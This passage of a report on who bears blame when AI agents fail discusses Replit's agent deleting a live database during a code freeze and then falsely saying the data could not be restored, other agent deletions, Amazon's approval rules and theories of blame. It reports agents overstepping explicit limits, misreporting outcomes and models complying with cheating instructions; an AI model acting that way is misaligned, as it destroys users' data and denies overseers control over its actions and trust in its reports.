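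Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours so users could undo them, but deletion commands sent directly by software took effect at once. Railway extended the delay to those commands and to backups.

### Replit's shared database

The agent that deleted a live database during a code freeze, mentioned near the start of this report, belonged to Replit, a platform for building software by describing it in plain English. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app on Replit. After nine days, the agent deleted records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. According to SaaStr, it had kept changing code during the freeze despite eleven warnings in capital letters. SFist (2025) reported that Lemkin had also told it to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

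The human in this case had explicitly withheld approval, but that did not stop the agent. Replit's design gave the agent this access, because apps used the same database for testing and live data, and the agent could write to it. SaaStr says nobody could enforce a true code freeze on the platform. It half accepts some blame for never imagining that testing and live data shared a database.

The agent then falsely told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself. The Stack was less sympathetic to him and pointed out that Replit's documentation described the restore function. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that, knowing what he now knew about AI, he would have challenged the agent's claim.

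Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "Unacceptable and should never be possible" and didn't blame his customer. He offered a refund and announced that Replit would separate the databases. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database, while published apps use another. Replit also promised a mode that would let users plan with the agent without it changing anything, though SaaStr doubted that this would enforce a freeze.

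### Should senior engineers approve AI-assisted changes?

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site failed for nearly six hours. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. In the note, prepared for a meeting on 10 March, senior vice-president Dave Treadwell wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on any AI-assisted change.

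Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements. It says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, which gave an engineer inaccurate advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code. It also says the newspaper corrected some of its first report. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports both the rule and the denial.

Somebody deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes from the document before the meeting, according to the newspaper's reporting cited in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). They may have wanted to hide an embarrassing cause, or to correct a claim that the evidence didn't support. Treadwell may also have described a rule that Amazon then decided not to adopt. Either way, other companies are likely to consider the same rule.

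A senior engineer might well have noticed that the advice in the March incident came from an outdated page. The Kiro outage would have been harder to catch, because a senior colleague approving the task before the agent started wouldn't have seen the deletion in the request. The colleague would have had to ask what the engineer's role allowed the agent to delete.

The other difficulty is that reviewers have limited time. Suppose a senior engineer reviews the work of eight people who each submit five AI-assisted changes a day. Spending 15 minutes on each change would take ten hours. Spending two minutes would take 80 minutes in total, but the engineer would be signing off on code they had barely read. *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an Amazon engineer who said people had come to rely on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". The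 article also cites a survey by the technology company Fastly in which nearly 30% of senior engineers said that fixing AI output used up most of the time it had saved them, compared with 17% of junior developers.

The rule would add control if the company gave senior engineers time to read the changes and backed them when they refused one. If it added the duty and left their workload alone, the main effect would be to put a more senior name on each outage. The other changes depend less on anyone's attention:

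| Change | Would it help if nobody was paying attention? |
|---|---|
| Replit gives the agent a separate development database | Yes. The agent's ordinary sessions don't touch live data |
| Railway delays deletions by 48 hours | Partly. Somebody has to notice within two days |
| AWS requires peer review for access to live systems | It depends on whether the reviewer narrows the access |
| Senior engineers approve AI-assisted changes (reported, and denied by Amazon) | No |

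AWS's peer review could be a strong control if it means a colleague examines each grant of access, since the problem was with access. The Stack noted that Amazon hadn't said who counted as a peer, or whether the rule covered access granted to an agent.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that people who work with automated systems can absorb the blame when those systems fail. This protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots lost control. Much of the criticism afterwards was about the pilots' errors, although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at that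 altitude.

The theory predicts that blame will fall on whoever was closest to the agent, even if that person controlled little of what happened. The three cases can test this. The Kiro engineer fits the first half of the prediction. In its statement, Amazon blamed a "user" and didn't discuss the decision to give agents their users' permissions. But Amazon didn't name the engineer, and it changed its access rules. How much control the engineer had depends on who set up the role.

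Crane fits the theory less well. He was close to the agent, and strangers blamed him, but he was also the founder, and his company had chosen the agent, created the token and left it where the agent could find it. He lacked one important fact, how much the token could do. The Replit case goes against the theory, because the vendor's chief executive publicly took the blame, while the person giving the agent orders got an apology and a refund.

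People who use an agent sometimes deserve the blame they get when it fails. Nolan describes an engineer, Alexey Grigorev, whose website Claude Code destroyed because of a setup mistake on his new laptop. Grigorev wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and had removed the safety checks himself. He could have kept them, so he was not a crumple zone, meaning a person blamed for a failure they had little control over.

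Elish's idea may apply better to approvers than to any of these people. A senior engineer who has to approve 40 changes a day, but doesn't control headcount, deadlines, or the target for using AI, has just enough authority to look responsible when a change fails.

### Blame avoidance and defensive records

If extra approvals do so little, why would an organization add them? In *The Blame Game* (2011), the political scientist Christopher Hood argued that avoiding blame shapes much of what officials and managers do. He described three kinds of strategy, and each has a possible counterpart here:

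- **Presentation** means arguing about what happened. Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence".
- **Agency** means arranging for someone else to be responsible. Crane pointed to two vendors, and Railway's chief executive pointed to the customer's AI.
- **Policy** means adopting procedures that reduce the decision-maker's exposure. A manager who requires a senior signature on every change can say after an outage that the rule existed and someone failed to follow it properly.

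Michael Power, a professor of accounting, distinguished two kinds of risk in *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004). One is the original risk, which here could be an agent deleting a database. The other is a secondary risk to the organization's own reputation if that happens. He worried that professionals who fear the secondary risk put their effort into records that will look defensible later. They may fill an approval with caveats and commit to less, because a clear judgement could turn out to be wrong.

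Together these theories explain why approvals tend to accumulate. A new approval creates little work for the manager who orders it, since other people do the reviewing, but removing it later is risky because the next failure will look like a result of the removal, even if the approval had never stopped anything.

The three cases only partly support the theories. Replit and Railway responded to public embarrassment mainly by changing what software could do. Both sold the product with the weak default, so they could fix that default for every customer at once, and another deletion would have lost them business. A company whose problem is spread across thousands of engineers and systems has no single default to fix, so an approval rule is more tempting.

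Hood's account is also easy to overuse. It can explain a denial as blame avoidance, but it can also explain an apology like Masad's that way, as an easy means of ending a bad news story. Because it fits both reactions, it can't be used to judge whether a particular company is being honest. Amazon, for example, may have called the Kiro outage an access problem because that was the cause.

### The responsibility gap

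Elish worried that the wrong person would be blamed, whereas the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that there might be nobody who could fairly be blamed. He started from the common view that people are responsible for what they control, and that control requires knowing how a thing will behave and being able to influence it. Neither the manufacturer nor the user has that kind of control over a machine that keeps learning. Matthias thought society had to either give up such machines or accept a gap in responsibility that traditional ideas couldn't close.

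In the PocketOS deletion, nobody asked the agent to delete anything, and it took several steps that no person had planned. Crane published what he called a confession, in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. But a language model's explanation of its past action is new text produced in answer to a question. It isn't a reliable record of why the agent acted, and it doesn't make the agent someone who can answer for the loss.

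The usual reply to Matthias is that whoever chose to deploy the machine and set its limits remains answerable for those choices. PocketOS could have kept the token away from the agent or held a separate backup. Railway could have made narrow tokens the default and delayed deletions, as it now does. Cursor could have enforced its guardrails in software. Each could have prevented the damage without predicting what the agent would do, knowing only that agents sometimes guess wrong.

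On that view, these failures involve Bovens's problem of many hands more than a true responsibility gap. Many people made identifiable choices, and the hard part is dividing responsibility among them. The same is true of the Kiro and Replit failures.

The reply is weaker if the people in charge had taken every reasonable precaution, though it is unclear whether they had in the Hugging Face incident. The people who ran the agent would still be accountable in Bovens's sense, because they could have to explain what they did. But they might not deserve blame, and insisting on it could make them the kind of scapegoat Elish described.

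### Delegation, honesty and blame

The reply to Matthias treats setting an agent's goals and limits as a responsible act. The experiments in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis and colleagues, 2025) suggest that people behave worse when they do this than when they do the task themselves. Participants earned money according to the die rolls they reported, from one cent for a 1 to six cents for a 6. Only they saw the rolls, so cheating was easy. In the first study, 597 people each had ten rolls. Some reported the results themselves, while others delegated the reporting to a machine by writing a rule for each number, choosing its training data, or setting a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

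About 95% of people were honest when they reported their own die rolls, and about 75% were honest when they wrote explicit rules for a machine to report them. When people only set the machine a goal, between 12% and 16% were honest across the first two studies. A rule such as "if the roll is 1, report 6" is plainly an instruction to lie, but moving a dial towards profit lets people get false reports without explicitly asking for them.

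At most 60 cents was at stake in the experiment, and nobody in it had a job or a reputation to lose. Still, the difference between a rule and a goal matters for sign-offs. Few directors would approve an instruction to refuse valid refunds, but a director might approve "reduce refund costs by 20%", which an agent could achieve by refusing valid refunds. This is another reason for the approval record to list the agent's permitted actions as well as its purpose.

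Later studies in the same project compared how people and language models responded to the instructions. The models were far more likely than people to comply with a request to cheat fully. Specific prohibitions reduced this but usually didn't eliminate it. When the retailer replaces a human clerk with an agent, it may lose a safeguard without noticing, because the clerk could have objected to a bad instruction.

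Vague goals may also reduce the blame placed on the person in charge. In experiments for *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about a human and an AI system that obtained money by hacking banks. When one explicitly told the other to hack, participants blamed the human more, whether the human gave the order or carried it out. When one only asked the other to make money and the other decided on its own to hack, participants blamed the hacker more, even if it was the AI.

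Combined with the die-roll results, this is worrying because a vague goal makes it easier for people to get dishonest work done and also leads observers to blame them less for it. But the two findings come from different tasks, and no experiment here followed the same decision from the instruction to the blame.

Blame can also depend on how human the agent seems. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, people who saw more of a mind in an AI system blamed the system more and its company less. That result was only a correlation, so the researchers then ran an experiment that varied how much of a mind the AI seemed to have. If the link is causal, an agent that says it "panicked", as Replit's did, could draw blame away from the company that gave it access. Lemkin and Crane both published their agents' apologies but still blamed the vendors.

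People can blame even a system they regard as a tool. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, 746 people read about a human driver with an AI assistant. Of these, 388 read a version that ended badly and 358 read one that ended well. Participants held the assistant partly responsible. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, people in the US, Japan and Germany judged an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. Many were willing to hold the weapon morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans involved.

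Studies differ on whether people blame automated systems more or less than humans. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites one study in which people blamed the automated member of a driving team less than the human when both made mistakes, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more. The result seems to depend on the comparison researchers set up.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* also examines how mock jurors divide fault when they can no longer assign any to the AI. Courts face the same question because software can't pay. Suppose jurors think a retailer's agent was 40% at fault for a loss, the retailer 28%, and a customer who ignored two warning emails 32%. If the judge tells them to leave out the agent and they keep the other shares in proportion, the retailer's share becomes 47% and the customer's 53%. In many US states, a claimant who is more than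 half at fault recovers nothing, so the customer would lose the whole claim because jurors had first blamed the agent.

### Signs that a sign-off assigns control

A sign-off gives the signer control only if a refusal prevents the action. The easiest way to check is to see what happens when the signer does nothing. If the launch goes ahead after three days without a reply, the signature is a formality. Lemkin had clearly refused permission, but the agent still had write access, so his refusal did not stop it. The power to refuse needs technical enforcement, such as credentials that don't work until the signer approves.

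The record should also contain some refusals, including requests that a signer sent back for narrower permissions. A high approval rate proves little, as the figures on change boards showed, but a long run with no refusals is suspicious. If 2% of requests deserved refusal and the signer caught every one, the chance of 200 straight approvals would be less than 2%. What happened to the people who refused also matters. If a signer refused a request in March and somebody else had the job by May, the new signer will have concluded that refusing puts the job at risk.

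If every one of a company's incident reports ends with "the engineer should have checked" or "the reviewer should have noticed", the company is probably blaming the people with the least power to change things. A useful report also records who chose the permissions, set the deadline and decided how many changes one person would review. Those people should have to answer questions, and sometimes face consequences, even though their names aren't on the approval.

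Suppose the invented retailer's head of fraud prevention had told the engineer to have account closures working before the holiday sales. After 3,000 honest customers lost their accounts, the engineer would be the easiest person to blame, because only the engineer's name would be on the ticket. The retailer could record on every request for a new power who asked for it and who set the deadline. The head of fraud prevention would then have to explain why the deadline left no time for tests.
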